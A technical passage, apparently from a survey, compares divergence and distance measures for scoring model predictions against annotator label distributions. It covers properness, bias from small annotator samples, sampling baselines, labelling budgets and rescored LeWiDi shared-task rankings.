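Sum invariance and scale sensitivity had a different meaning in earlier work. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, defined them for outcomes on a number line. Under their definition of scale sensitivity, the score must fall when all the outcomes move closer together. Suppose one distribution has everything at 0 and the other has everything at 1. If the second moves to ½, W1 falls from 1 to ½, but Manhattan distance stays at its maximum of 2, so it is not scale sensitive in this sense.

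In their scale test, Rizzi and colleagues multiply the probabilities instead of the outcomes, and Manhattan distance passes. JSD gets the opposite result on both properties. It fails the original scale test because it ignores how far apart outcomes are. It passes the original sum invariance test, which adds the same independent random amount to both outcomes, because added noise can't make it easier to tell which distribution an outcome came from. For ordered ratings, the original scale test is more useful because it separates W1 from scores that ignore the order.

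The triangle inequality has a better justification than the general consistency that Rizzi and colleagues ask for. *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them* (2022) points out that the available labels may only approximate the true ones, and that a distance guarantees the measured result is not too far from the true one. If the TV between the annotators' label shares and the wider population's is 0.05, a model's TV from the annotators is within 0.05 of its TV from the population. KL divergence has no such guarantee. If all the annotators choose the same label, a model that gives that label 100% has a KL divergence of zero from the annotators, but if 1% of the population would choose the other label, its KL divergence from the population is infinite.

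### Equal penalties for equal errors

The most important disagreement is about the fair penalty. When annotators split 90/10, a prediction of 100/0 is off by ten points and a prediction of 70/30 by twenty, but cross-entropy is 2.763 for the first and 0.441 for the second. This happens because the logarithm in cross-entropy responds to ratios. Rizzi and colleagues call the result unfair and attribute it partly to the entropy of the reference, but both predictions have the same reference, so its entropy cancels out. The 100/0 prediction gets the higher cross-entropy with any clipping constant below about 0.012, so the order doesn't depend on the constant they chose.

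How much worse an overconfident error should score is a choice that mathematics doesn't settle. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) compares three proper scores, all of which reward a model for reporting the true distribution, on pairs of two-label predictions with equal errors in opposite directions. The logarithmic score is always better for the less confident prediction, unless the true split is even. The *Brier score*, which uses squared differences, is the same for both. The *spherical score*, which divides the probability of the actual outcome by the length of the prediction vector, √Σ qᵢ², is better for the more confident one. For a 90/10 split, the expected spherical score falls short of its best value by 0.0046 for a prediction of 99/1 and by 0.0065 for 81/19.

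Machete also proves that the logarithmic score can favour an underconfident prediction over an overconfident one with a smaller error. For the 90/10 item, a prediction of 98.6/1.4 has a KL divergence of 0.114 and a prediction of 70/30 has one of 0.116. KL therefore penalises an overconfident error of 8.6 points about as much as an underconfident error of 20 points, whereas TV penalises the underconfident error more than twice as much.

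*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the logarithmic score to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* goes further and defends the infinite penalty for an outcome that a forecaster called impossible. Reinhard Selten had objected that this penalty makes a wrong zero unforgivable. McCutcheon replies that a forecaster who really believed the zero would accept any number of bets against the outcome, at any odds, and lose them all if it occurred. By this reasoning, C deserves its last place because it gave zero probability to a rating that one annotator in ten chose.

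The reply doesn't cover zeros that come from a handful of sampled answers, and it gives no support to the particular value of 2.44.

Selten made a related complaint that the logarithmic score is too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities that nobody can estimate well. McCutcheon answers with a coin toss that has a one in 100,000 chance of an odd result, such as landing on its edge. A forecaster who gives that result a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ instead of 10⁻⁵ loses only about 0.001 nats on average, because the penalty almost never applies. This defence works only when the missed outcome is rare, such as a label that one annotator in 100,000 would choose. It doesn't apply to C, which missed a label with a 10% share.

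McCutcheon also rejects symmetry, and his argument can be adapted to annotation. Suppose annotators answer two independent questions about a comment, and 25% call it toxic and 50% call it sarcastic. One model predicts 50% for toxicity, and another predicts 25% for sarcasm. Each model is exactly right on the other question. Squared error penalizes the two mistakes equally when each question is scored separately. If a researcher combines the answers into four labels, such as "toxic and sarcastic", the sum of squared errors is 0.063 for the first model and 0.078 for the second, though neither has made a new mistake. KL divergence avoids this problem because a correct prediction on an independent question adds nothing to the divergence.

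This is a good argument against squared error, and therefore against Euclidean distance, but not against symmetry in general. TV is symmetric, and it is 0.25 for both models before and after the researcher combines the questions. JSD doesn't change either. McCutcheon's conclusion holds because he is choosing among proper scores, and Selten had shown that symmetry, together with his other requirements, leaves only the squared score. TV is not a proper score, and it can reward overconfidence when the reference is a single annotator's label. None of Rizzi and colleagues' requirements rules this out.

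### Items with more than two labels

For items with more labels, Rizzi and colleagues add two requirements and test only Manhattan and Euclidean distance against them. One requirement is that a prediction whose top label matches the annotators' must score better than one whose top label differs. In their example, the annotators' label shares are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8.

| Prediction | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 | Label 4 | Manhattan distance |
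|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct top label | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Wrong top label | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

KL divergence and JSD rank the prediction with the correct top label first, but only narrowly, with scores of 0.375 against 0.394 for KL divergence and 0.103 against 0.107 nats for JSD. Euclidean distance can even rank a prediction with the wrong top label first. When the annotators' shares are 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, a prediction of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 has the correct top label and a distance of 0.20. A prediction of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 has the wrong top label but a distance of only 0.14. Manhattan distance gives the same order, at 0.4 and 0.2.

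This is probably not a fault. In that last example, the prediction with the wrong top label has two shares exactly right and the other two wrong by ten points, while the other prediction is wrong by ten points on all four. The requirement also contradicts the fair penalty. If annotators split 51/49, the requirement favors a prediction of 100/0, which has the correct top label but is off by 49 points, over a prediction of 49/51, which has the wrong top label but is off by two points. The fair penalty favors the opposite order, so no score can satisfy both. Accuracy already measures whether the top label is correct, so a researcher who cares about that can report accuracy alongside the distance.

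The other new requirement concerns whether a model's error falls on one label or is spread over several. In the example, all the annotators chose the same label, and two models each gave it a probability of 0.8. One model put the remaining 0.2 on a single wrong label, and the other put 0.05 on each of four wrong labels. (The printed predictions contain misprints, but these numbers reproduce the printed distances.) Manhattan distance is 0.4 for both models, while Euclidean distance is 0.283 for the concentrated error and 0.224 for the spread one. Rizzi and colleagues consider both results wrong because they think the model with fewer wrong labels should score better. However, their formula doesn't express this preference. It only requires that a score never reverse the order given by Manhattan distance, and Manhattan distance meets that requirement by definition.

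KL divergence and JSD also tie on this example, and McCutcheon would defend the tie. He imagines a coin toss, followed by a die roll only if the coin lands tails. Two forecasters agree about the coin but disagree about the die. If the coin lands heads, nobody rolls the die, so the result gives no reason to score one forecaster above the other. Similarly, annotators who all chose one label provide no evidence about how a model should have divided the other 20% of its probability. This argument is reasonable for nominal labels. On a rating scale, however, the annotators' choice is evidence about the other labels, because some are closer to it. If everyone chose 5, W1 is 0.2 for a model that put the other 20% on rating 4 and 0.5 for one that spread it evenly over ratings 1 to 4.

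One of the examples reveals a serious problem with Euclidean distance. Annotators split 30/70 between the last two of six labels. One model spreads its probability evenly over the four labels that nobody chose, and another puts all of its probability on the label that 30% chose. Euclidean distance rates the first model as closer to the annotators (0.91 versus 0.99), although that model gives no probability to either label they chose.

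| Score | All on unchosen labels | All on the 30% label |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Total variation distance | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence, bits | 1.00 | 0.49 |

Euclidean distance ranks the model that got nothing right ahead of the model that matched 30% of the annotators. Because it squares the errors, many small errors add less to the distance than a few large ones with the same total, so the problem gets worse with more labels. If the first model could spread its probability over ten unchosen labels instead of four, its Euclidean distance would fall to 0.82.

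Rizzi and colleagues conclude that neither Euclidean nor Manhattan distance allows a fair comparison of models on more than two labels, and that researchers need a new score. Their examples support that conclusion for Euclidean distance. Their evidence against Manhattan distance, and so against TV, is weaker because it consists of two ties that are easy to defend and one ranking that looks correct.

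### From one item to a ranking of models

*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026), a study of how annotators interpret political tweets, responds differently to Rizzi and colleagues. It argues that we should expect rankings to change because the scores measure different things, and it groups its own measures by what they test. A rank correlation between the model's uncertainty and the annotators' entropy tests whether the model identifies the contested tweets. Manhattan distance and soft cross-entropy measure how far the prediction is from the annotators' votes, and a calibration measure tests the model's confidence. The paper warns that a model can do well on the distance measures for contested tweets by predicting close to 50/50 for every tweet.

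Most of the reversals among A, B, C and D can reasonably be read as differences in what the scores measure about the annotators. W1 ranks A ahead of D because it measures how far apart the ratings are, while TV ranks D ahead because it measures how many ratings would have to change. The exception is C's move from last to first under KL divergence, which results from changing a constant in the code.

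An example with one item proves that a reversal is possible and shows what causes it. Whether the reversal affects a ranking of models depends on how often they make these errors. Suppose every item in a dataset has the same reference distribution as the comment rated from 1 to 5. One model makes D's error on every item. Another is perfect on most items but misses a label, as C does, on the rest. The second model always has the better average TV, at most 0.10 compared with 0.20. With a clipping constant of 10⁻¹², it has the worse average KL divergence if it misses a label on more than 13.5% of items (0.330/2.440). At 5%, the second model is better on both scores. This reversal may not occur for a classifier whose softmax never produces a zero.

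The formulas can't establish whether the true figure is nearer 5% or 50%, so researchers have to count. Bickel (2007) gives a good example in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*. He first worked out how far the three scores could differ in principle for the same probability on the correct answer. He then simulated groups of forecasters and rescored real exams. In those exams, 1,030 Stanford students over five years had assigned probabilities to four possible answers for each of 15 questions.

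Over the whole exam, the rankings under the logarithmic and squared scores correlated at 0.991. On individual questions the correlation fell as low as 0.906, and on one question, replacing the logarithmic score with the squared one would have moved a tenth of the students down the ranking by at least 21% of the class size. Bickel also reanalysed an older experiment in which 30 people forecast the weather. The logarithmic and spherical rankings correlated at 0.830, but one person moved 15 places. Individual entries can therefore change rank a lot even when the correlation over the whole group is high, which matters in a competition where people mostly look at the top few places.

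These correlations don't carry over to annotator distributions. Each exam question had one correct answer, and if there had been only two possible answers, the three scores would have ranked the students identically on any single question. When the reference is a distribution, the scores can rank two predictions in opposite orders even with only two labels, as the 100/0 and 70/30 predictions show. The closest equivalent to Bickel's exam data is a competition with annotator labels. When Rizzi and colleagues rescored the 2023 competition with Manhattan distance instead of cross-entropy, most teams' ranks changed.

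## Scoring against a small sample of annotators

The examples so far treated the share of annotators who chose each label as exact. But most datasets have only three to ten annotators per item, and a different group of the same size would often give different shares. If 90% of a population would call a comment harmless, all five people in a random group will call it harmless 59% of the time, four will 33% of the time, and three or fewer will 8% of the time. Researchers want to know which model's predictions are closest to the population's labels, but they can only compare the predictions with labels from the five people they asked.

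Let p* stand for the population's shares and p, as before, for the shares among n annotators chosen at random. A model that predicts p* exactly won't match every group of annotators, but it should get the best score on average. Only some common scores meet this condition.

### Proper scores

A proper score has its best expected value when the model predicts the true distribution. *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models* (Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl, 2013) extends this idea from single outcomes to groups of observations. It defines a divergence as *k-proper* if, for groups of k observations, no prediction has a lower expected divergence than the true distribution. For annotator labels, k is the number of annotators, n.

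Cross-entropy passes for any number of annotators. Each annotator chooses label i with probability p*ᵢ, so the expected value of the share pᵢ is p*ᵢ, even with one annotator. Cross-entropy is a weighted sum of these shares, so its expected value is

E[CE(p, q)] = −Σ p*ᵢ log qᵢ = CE(p*, q),

which is lowest when q = p*. KL divergence differs only by the entropy of p, which doesn't depend on the model, so the best prediction is still p*.

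The squared Euclidean distance passes too:

E[Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²] = Σ (p*ᵢ − qᵢ)² + Σ p*ᵢ(1 − p*ᵢ)/n.

The last term is the random variation in the annotators' shares, which no model can change. The same algebra, applied to cumulative shares, works for the squared Cramér distance and the ranked probability score. The unsquared Euclidean distance lacks this property, because with two labels it equals √2 times TV, which is not proper.

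For KL divergence, the result holds only in the direction from annotators to model. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues print the formula in the opposite direction, but their proof applies to the divergence that comes from the logarithmic score, which *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025) gives as KL(annotators‖model). According to the same review, KL divergence is the only one of the f-divergences, which also include TV and JSD, that corresponds to a proper score.

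### Total variation distance and the median

With two labels, TV is |p₁ − q₁|, where p₁ is the share of sampled annotators who chose the first label and q₁ is the predicted share. Raising q₁ slightly brings the prediction closer to every group of annotators whose share is above q₁ and further from every group whose share is below it. The expected distance is therefore lowest when q₁ is the median of p₁, where a group is equally likely to fall on either side. This median often differs from the true share, which is always the mean of p₁.

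When five annotators label the comment that 90% of the population would call harmless, all five will call it harmless more often than not. In that case, a prediction of 100/0 is ten percentage points closer to their labels than the correct 90/10, and in every other case it is ten points further away. The 100/0 prediction therefore has a lower expected TV, at 0.100 compared with 0.118 for the correct prediction.

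Adding items makes this worse. The certain model has the better average TV about 96% of the time on 100 such comments, and almost always on 1,000.

Bellemare and colleagues use the same numbers in an example. A prediction that gives one label probability 1 has the lowest expected TV whenever it is more likely than not that all n annotators choose that label, which means whenever the label's true share is above 0.5^(1/n). This threshold is 0.79 for three annotators, 0.87 for five, 0.93 for ten and 0.993 for 100.

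TV doesn't always reward overconfidence. If the true share is 0.85, the median share observed in samples of five annotators is 0.80. Predicting 0.80 has an expected TV of 0.127, compared with 0.133 for predicting 0.85 and 0.150 for predicting 1. Minimizing expected TV therefore moves predictions towards shares that n annotators can produce. With more than two labels, the medians for the individual labels may not add up to 1, so the best prediction can't always match all of them.

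JSD has no equally simple rule, but the best prediction is easy to find numerically. The table shows which probability for the majority label gives the best expected score.

| Annotators | True share | KL divergence or squared distance | JSD | TV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.67 |

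In these examples, JSD always favors some overconfidence. TV favors it only in some of them, but more strongly. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues found a similar problem with the Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the shares. In simulations with 1, 2, 5, 6 and 10 observations, a prediction of 0.10 had a better expected score than a prediction of the true share, 0.25.

TV still penalizes a model for being certain about contested items. If 60% of the population would choose one label, a certain prediction has an expected TV of 0.40 with five annotators, compared with 0.166 for the correct prediction. In a mix of these items and 90/10 items, a model that is always certain would beat the correct one only if about 93% or more of the items were 90/10. A more realistic risk is a model that predicts contested items well but rounds the clearer ones up to certainty. TV would rank it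 above a model that is right about both.

### Wasserstein distance and the cumulative medians

W1 sums |Pₖ − Qₖ| over the boundaries of the scale, so the best Qₖ at each boundary is the median of the annotators' cumulative share. Unlike the separate medians for TV, these medians always form a valid distribution, because cumulative shares never decrease from one boundary to the next and therefore their medians don't either.

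Suppose the shares from the earlier constructed example (0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.30 for ratings 1 to 5) describe the whole population, and five people rate the comment.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Population, cumulative | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Median cumulative share, five annotators | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Prediction with the best expected W1 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

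The best prediction under W1 gives rating 4 one and a half times its true share and gives rating 2 no probability. Its expected W1 is 0.434, compared with 0.464 for the correct distribution. The squared version of the score reverses this order: it is 0.132 for the narrower prediction and 0.102 for the correct distribution.

Thorarinsdottir and colleagues show that the same thing happens on a continuous scale. If outcomes are equally likely anywhere between 0 and 1 and the reference is a single observation, a prediction that puts all its probability on 0.5 has an expected W1 of 1/4, while the correct distribution has 1/3. In their simulations, predictions that put equal weight on k evenly spaced points still scored better than the correct distribution for groups of up to 25 observations. They conclude that W1 encourages predictions with too little spread.

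Bellemare and colleagues recommend the Cramér distance instead. They prove that, among scores that sum the cumulative differences raised to some power, only the squared one avoids the bias. They also trained a neural network to predict the year of a song, with one correct year per song. Training on the Cramér distance gave a lower W1 on new songs than training on W1. This is probably due more to the difficulty of training on W1 than to the choice of evaluation score, since a model that had truly minimised W1 would have had the lowest W1. The proof is therefore a better reason than the experiment to be careful with W1 as a score.

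### The sampling baseline

Even a perfect model doesn't get a score of zero against a small group of annotators. The score it gets from random variation alone is the *sampling baseline*. If a population splits evenly between two labels and the model predicts 50/50, five annotators can't match it. They split three to two with probability 20/32, four to one with probability 10/32 and five to nil with probability 2/32, so the expected TV is

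(20 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5)/32 = 0.1875.

The table gives the baselines for this item with different numbers of annotators, with JSD and KL divergence in nats.

| Annotators | TV | JSD | KL divergence | (K − 1)/(2n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.065 | 0.216 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.188 | 0.032 | 0.116 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 0.123 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| 20 | 0.088 | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

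The last column approximates KL divergence with K labels, using the earlier result that it is about Σ dᵢ²/(2pᵢ) for small errors dᵢ. Here the errors come only from sampling, so the expected value of dᵢ² is p*ᵢ(1 − p*ᵢ)/n. Dividing by 2p*ᵢ and summing over the labels gives Σ (1 − p*ᵢ)/(2n), which is (K − 1)/(2n) because the shares sum to 1.

The baselines for KL divergence and JSD are roughly inversely proportional to the number of annotators. The TV baseline falls more slowly, in inverse proportion to the square root of that number, so halving it takes four times as many annotators.

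The TV baseline also depends on how much people disagree. With five annotators, it is 0.188 for a 50/50 item, 0.118 for 90/10 and 0.019 for 99/1. A higher TV on contested items therefore does not by itself show that a model predicts them less well. The KL baseline changes less from 50/50 (0.116) to 90/10 (0.106), but it drops to 0.031 for 99/1 because five annotators rarely include anyone who would choose the minority label.

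For KL divergence, the baseline is simply added to the model's real error:

E[KL(p‖q)] = KL(p*‖q) + E[KL(p‖p*)].

The second term is the same for every model, so a small group of annotators raises all the scores equally and leaves the expected gaps between models unchanged. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* gives an example from the three-label inference data, which has 100 annotators per item. Scored against all 100 annotators, a model trained on soft labels had a KL divergence of 0.136, and the best model trained with label smoothing had 0.175. In a second test, the models were scored against 20 annotators whose labels had not been used in training. The scores rose to 0.171 and 0.212, but the gap between them barely changed, from 0.039 to 0.041. The approximation predicts that each score will rise by 0.04, because the second term grows from 0.01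 to 0.05. The actual rises were close to this, at 0.035 and 0.037. The comparison is imperfect because the soft-label model in the second test had only 80 annotators per item to learn from.

This affects the earlier comparison of the best entries on ArMIS and MD-Agreement, whose KL divergences were roughly 0.25 and 0.13. The approximate baseline is 0.17 for ArMIS, which has three annotators per item, and 0.10 for MD-Agreement, which has five. Random variation could therefore account for most of each score and more than half of the gap between them. The true baselines may be lower, since many items had little disagreement.

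This kind of subtraction doesn't work for TV. If a model predicts 90/10 when the population splits 50/50, its TV is 0.40 from the population and 0.406, on average, from a sample of five annotators. Subtracting the baseline of 0.188, which is a perfect model's expected TV from such a sample, would leave 0.22, about half the real error. Sampling raises TV much more for a perfect model than for a bad one, so it makes good and bad models look more alike.

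### Predictions from a few sampled answers

When researchers estimate a model's distribution by sampling its answers, the prediction has random error too. Linzmayer and colleagues had five physicians rate the urgency of each ambiguous medical case and sampled each language model five times. Suppose that both physicians in general and the model would split evenly between two urgency levels on a case. The expected TV between five physicians and five answers is 0.246, compared with 0.188 if the model's probabilities were known exactly. Sampling the model 100 times would reduce it to about 0.188. With only five answers, KL divergence would be infinite on about 6% of such cases, because the model would give the same answer all five times and at least one physician would choose the other level.

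Sampling error also penalises models that spread their probability. A model that always gives the same answer has no sampling error, but a model that predicts 70/30 does. With m sampled answers, the expected squared distance from the population's shares is

Σ (p*ᵢ − qᵢ)² + Σ qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)/m.

When a model's distribution is estimated from sampled answers, sampling noise adds a term to the expected score that depends on the model's own probabilities, so even a proper score can reward overconfidence. For example, the score might be the squared distance, summed over two labels, between the frequencies in five sampled model answers and the true annotator distribution. If annotators split 70/30, the model gets the best expected score by giving the majority label a probability of 0.75. If they split 90/10, the best probability is 1.00, which gives an expected squared distance of 0.020, compared with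 0.036 for the correct probability of 0.90.

Model answers usually cost much less than human annotations, so the simplest solution is to sample more answers or use the model's label probabilities if available. Researchers can also correct the squared distance by subtracting Σ q̂ᵢ(1 − q̂ᵢ)/(m − 1), where m is the number of sampled answers and q̂ᵢ is the share of them that gave label i. On average, this equals the extra term that sampling the model's answers adds to the squared distance.

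### How many annotators each measure needs

*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation* also tested how many annotators a model needs to learn from. It trained the same language model on soft labels from random subsets of 3 to 100 annotators per item, repeating each size with five subsets and five random starting points. It compared the results with those of a model trained on majority labels, using KL divergence and the correlation between the entropy of the model's predictions and that of the annotators' labels.

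| Annotators per training item | KL divergence | Share of improvement | Entropy correlation | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label only | 0.232 | 0% | 0.482 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.154 | 81% | 0.569 | 51% |
| 5 | 0.149 | 85% | 0.588 | 62% |
| 10 | 0.144 | 91% | 0.608 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.140 | 94% | 0.633 | 89% |
| 50 | 0.137 | 98% | 0.648 | 98% |
| 100 | 0.135 | 100% | 0.652 | 100% |

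KL divergence levels off at about 10 annotators, while the entropy correlation needs 20 to 50. The paper attributes this to KL divergence depending mostly on the majority label's share, which a few annotators estimate well, whereas entropy also depends on the smaller shares. A second test used 990 conversations, each rated safe or unsafe by at least 58 people. Three annotators gave 90% of the improvement in KL divergence but only 62% of the improvement in entropy correlation. The paper calls this test exploratory because the two datasets differ in many ways.

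These figures are about training. The test items kept all 100 annotators, so the table doesn't show that 10 annotators are enough to score a model. In the same paper, the entropy of 3 annotators' labels had a correlation of only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100 annotators' labels. The correlation was 0.74 for 10 annotators and 0.85 for 20. A model that matched the 100-annotator entropies exactly would therefore have scored just 0.44 in a test with 3 annotators per item. Testing whether a model can find contested items takes many more annotators than ranking models by KL divergence.

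Smoothing the training labels can partly make up for having few annotators. With 10 annotators, adding a third of a vote to each of the three labels lowered KL divergence from 0.150 to 0.137, almost equal to the 0.136 from 100 annotators in that comparison. Entropy correlation rose from 0.594 to 0.617, still below the 0.640 from 100 annotators. With three annotators, adding a full vote to each label was too much smoothing and raised KL divergence from 0.160 to 0.209.

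### More items or more annotators

A fixed budget can pay for many items with few annotators each, or fewer items with more annotators. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) studies this trade-off by simulation. It fits statistical models to real ratings, including toxicity ratings of comments, and generates new ratings from them. It also simulates two AI models, one that draws its answers from the same distribution as the annotators and one that draws from a slightly distorted version. It then checks how many items and ratings are needed to show a statistically significant difference between the two.

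Five to ten ratings per item were often too few. With 1,000 items, a comparison based on the error in each item's mean rating needed at least 25 annotators per item. For this measure and for W1, extra annotators helped more than extra items, and in some cases results kept improving up to about 100 annotators per item. When the comparison counted the items on which each model was closer to the annotators, extra items helped more than extra annotators, because a small change in an item's scores rarely changes which model is closer.

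The simulated models gave as many answers per item as there were annotators, so adding annotators also reduced the models' own sampling error. Sampling the models more often might therefore provide some of the same benefit at much lower cost.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of categorical labels, found that smaller labeling budgets could be enough. For every dataset tested, a total of 1,000 labels or fewer was enough on at least one measure. The smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than 10 annotators per item, and measures more sensitive to the full distribution did better with more annotators.

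By contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that a fixed budget is best spent on more items. Studies with one rating per document gave more stable rankings than studies with half as many documents and two ratings per document.

The formulas for the scores explain much of this disagreement. Cross-entropy is linear in the annotators' shares, so even one annotator per item gives an unbiased estimate of the gap between two models. With N items and n annotators per item, the variance of that estimate has the form

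A/N + B/(Nn),

where A is the variation between items and B the variation between annotators on the same item. A fixed budget fixes Nn and therefore the second term. The first term is smallest when N is as large as possible, which means one annotator per item. An average of human ratings follows the same formula, which fits the result for documents.

The bias of TV and W1, however, depends on n, and adding items does not remove it. With five annotators per item, scoring 10,000 of the 90/10 comments would only make TV more certain to rank the wrong model first. Researchers who plan to use these scores should therefore spend more of their budget on annotators per item. Whatever score they use, they also need several annotators per item to see where people disagree.

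All of this assumes that each item gets a fresh random group of annotators. In practice the same people often label many items, so their individual habits don't average out as the dataset grows. If the same three people label everything, even a proper score rewards a model for learning their habits. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) simulated annotators who label many items and found that this raised the best number of annotators per item for mean absolute error, from 40 to 100 on the conversation safety data and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

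### Split-half baselines and other remedies

A sampling baseline helps readers judge how much of a score is noise, but p* is unknown for real items, so the baseline has to be estimated. One way is to split each item's annotators into two random halves and score one half against the other. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues used the same idea for climate models. They compared two historical temperature records and treated the gap as the best performance a model could reasonably reach, which three of the 15 models did.

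Split-half scores are too high to serve directly as the baseline. With ten annotators and an evenly divided population, two halves of five have an expected TV of 0.246 from each other, while a perfect model scored against all ten has an expected TV of 0.123. The halves differ more because both are samples and each is half the size of the full group. A model that predicts 70/30 for these items would average 0.213 and appear to beat the human baseline, even though its prediction is off by 20 percentage points.

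Dividing the split-half TV by two gives approximately the TV expected between the full group's label distribution and p*. For squared distance, dividing by four is exact on average, because the expected squared distance is 4/n times Σ p*ᵢ(1 − p*ᵢ) between two halves and 1/n times the same sum between the full group and p*. KL divergence is a poor choice for split halves because it is infinite whenever one half includes a label that the other half lacks.

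Another method is to draw n simulated labels from q for each item, score q against them, and average the results over the dataset. This average is what the model would score if its predictions were the true distributions. On the 90/10 comments with five annotators, the correct model would get 0.118 on both the simulated and the real labels. The certain model would get 0 on the simulated labels and 0.100 on the real ones, and this gap reveals its overconfidence even though its TV on the real labels is better than the correct model's. A clear gap between the two scores is evidence that the model is wrong, but a small gap doesn't prove it is right, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in the average.

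Correcting the score is simplest for squared distance. Subtracting Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/(n − 1) from each item's score gives an unbiased estimate of the squared distance from the population. An item's corrected score can be negative, so only the average over many items is meaningful. For example, if five annotators split four to one and the model predicts 90/10, the corrected score is 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06. For KL divergence, subtracting (K − 1)/(2n) makes datasets with different numbers of annotators easier to compare, but it does not change how models rank within one dataset.

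TV is still easier to interpret than a score in nats, and it doesn't need a clipping constant. The choice of that constant can change a ranking far more than TV's bias does. The bias is often small and shrinks with more annotators. The best prediction under TV can be 13 percentage points from the true share with five annotators, 7 with ten and less than 1 with 100.

It is therefore better to report a proper score next to TV than to replace TV. Cross-entropy is the usual choice when the model gives real probabilities. When the probabilities are estimated from a few sampled answers and some are zero as a result, squared distance is safer because it is proper for the annotators' labels, has an upper limit and needs no clipping. Like Euclidean distance, however, it penalizes errors too lightly when they are spread over many labels. For ordered ratings, the ranked probability score can be reported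 next to W1 in the same way. If TV ranks the more confident of two models higher by only 0.02 or 0.03 on a dataset with three to five annotators per item, and the proper score ranks the other model higher, TV's bias is a likely explanation.

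## Shared tasks scored with more than one measure

The ArMIS tweets, the sarcasm ratings and the question about aliens in earlier examples all come from the Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) series of competitions. Its organisers scored predicted distributions with cross-entropy in 2021 and 2023, then switched to Manhattan and Wasserstein distance in 2025. Rizzi and colleagues rescored the 2023 entries with other measures. For two-label items, their comparison is the most direct evidence of how often the choice of measure changes the ranking of real systems.

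### Cross-entropy in 2021 and 2023

*SemEval-2021 Task 12* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes the first edition, which had three text and two image datasets. The organisers reported F1 against a single correct label, and cross-entropy as the simplest way to compare a model with the annotators' full distribution. More than 100 groups signed up, but only one, UoR, submitted final predictions, so the results mostly compare UoR with the organisers' own models.

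Even among these few models, the ranking depended on the measure. On LabelMe, a set of outdoor photographs with eight possible labels, a model trained on majority labels had an F1 of 0.806 and a cross-entropy of 2.833. UoR's model had a slightly lower F1, 0.784, but a much better cross-entropy, 1.769. The majority-label model's cross-entropy was worse than the 2.079 (log 8) that a uniform prediction over the eight labels would have scored. On part-of-speech tags for words in tweets, the F1 scores were far apart, at 0.753 and 0.125, but the cross-entropies were almost the same, at 2.263 and 2.331.

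The largest gap in cross-entropy was on a humour dataset, in which annotators picked the funnier of two short texts. UoR scored 3.697 and the organisers' model 0.728, although UoR's predictions were supposed to come from that model. Uma and colleagues suspect that UoR submitted definite labels instead of probabilities, which cross-entropy penalises heavily. Predicting 50/50 for every pair would have scored 0.693, better than both.

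In 2023 the organisers made cross-entropy the main score and kept F1 only as extra information, because they could not assume that subjective items have a true label. The four datasets, all with binary labels, were ArMIS, MD-Agreement, HS-Brexit (1,120 tweets that six annotators labelled for hate speech) and ConvAbuse (about 4,000 conversations with chatbots that at least three annotators labelled for abuse). Thirty teams took part.

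Leonardelli and colleagues report that the rankings by F1 and cross-entropy were fairly similar overall. The two scores agreed least on contested items. When 40% to 60% of annotators had chosen each label, the 14 best systems' top labels were wrong 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

The two scores ranked one ArMIS entry very differently. The team Lon-eå reasoned that three annotators can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and tried functions that took this into account. Its entry tied for the highest F1 on the dataset, 84.8, but ranked 14th on cross-entropy, where its 0.666 was only slightly better than the score of a constant 50/50 prediction. This tactic might have done better under Manhattan distance, because with few annotators the prediction that minimizes the expected distance is often a share they can produce.

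### The 2023 entries rescored

Rizzi and colleagues recalculated the rankings for all four datasets with Manhattan distance, Euclidean distance and JSD. They tested differences between teams with the *Wilcoxon signed-rank test*, which ranks the differences between two systems on each item by size and checks whether the larger ones tend to favour the same system. The table gives averages over the four datasets.

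| Scores compared | Teams with a different rank | Mean change in position |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy and Manhattan | 79% | 2.1 |
| Cross-entropy and JSD | 75% | 2.0 |
| Cross-entropy and Euclidean | 73% | 2.0 |
| JSD and Euclidean | 23% | 0.4 |
| Manhattan and JSD | 21% | 0.4 |
| Manhattan and Euclidean | 2% | 0.1 |

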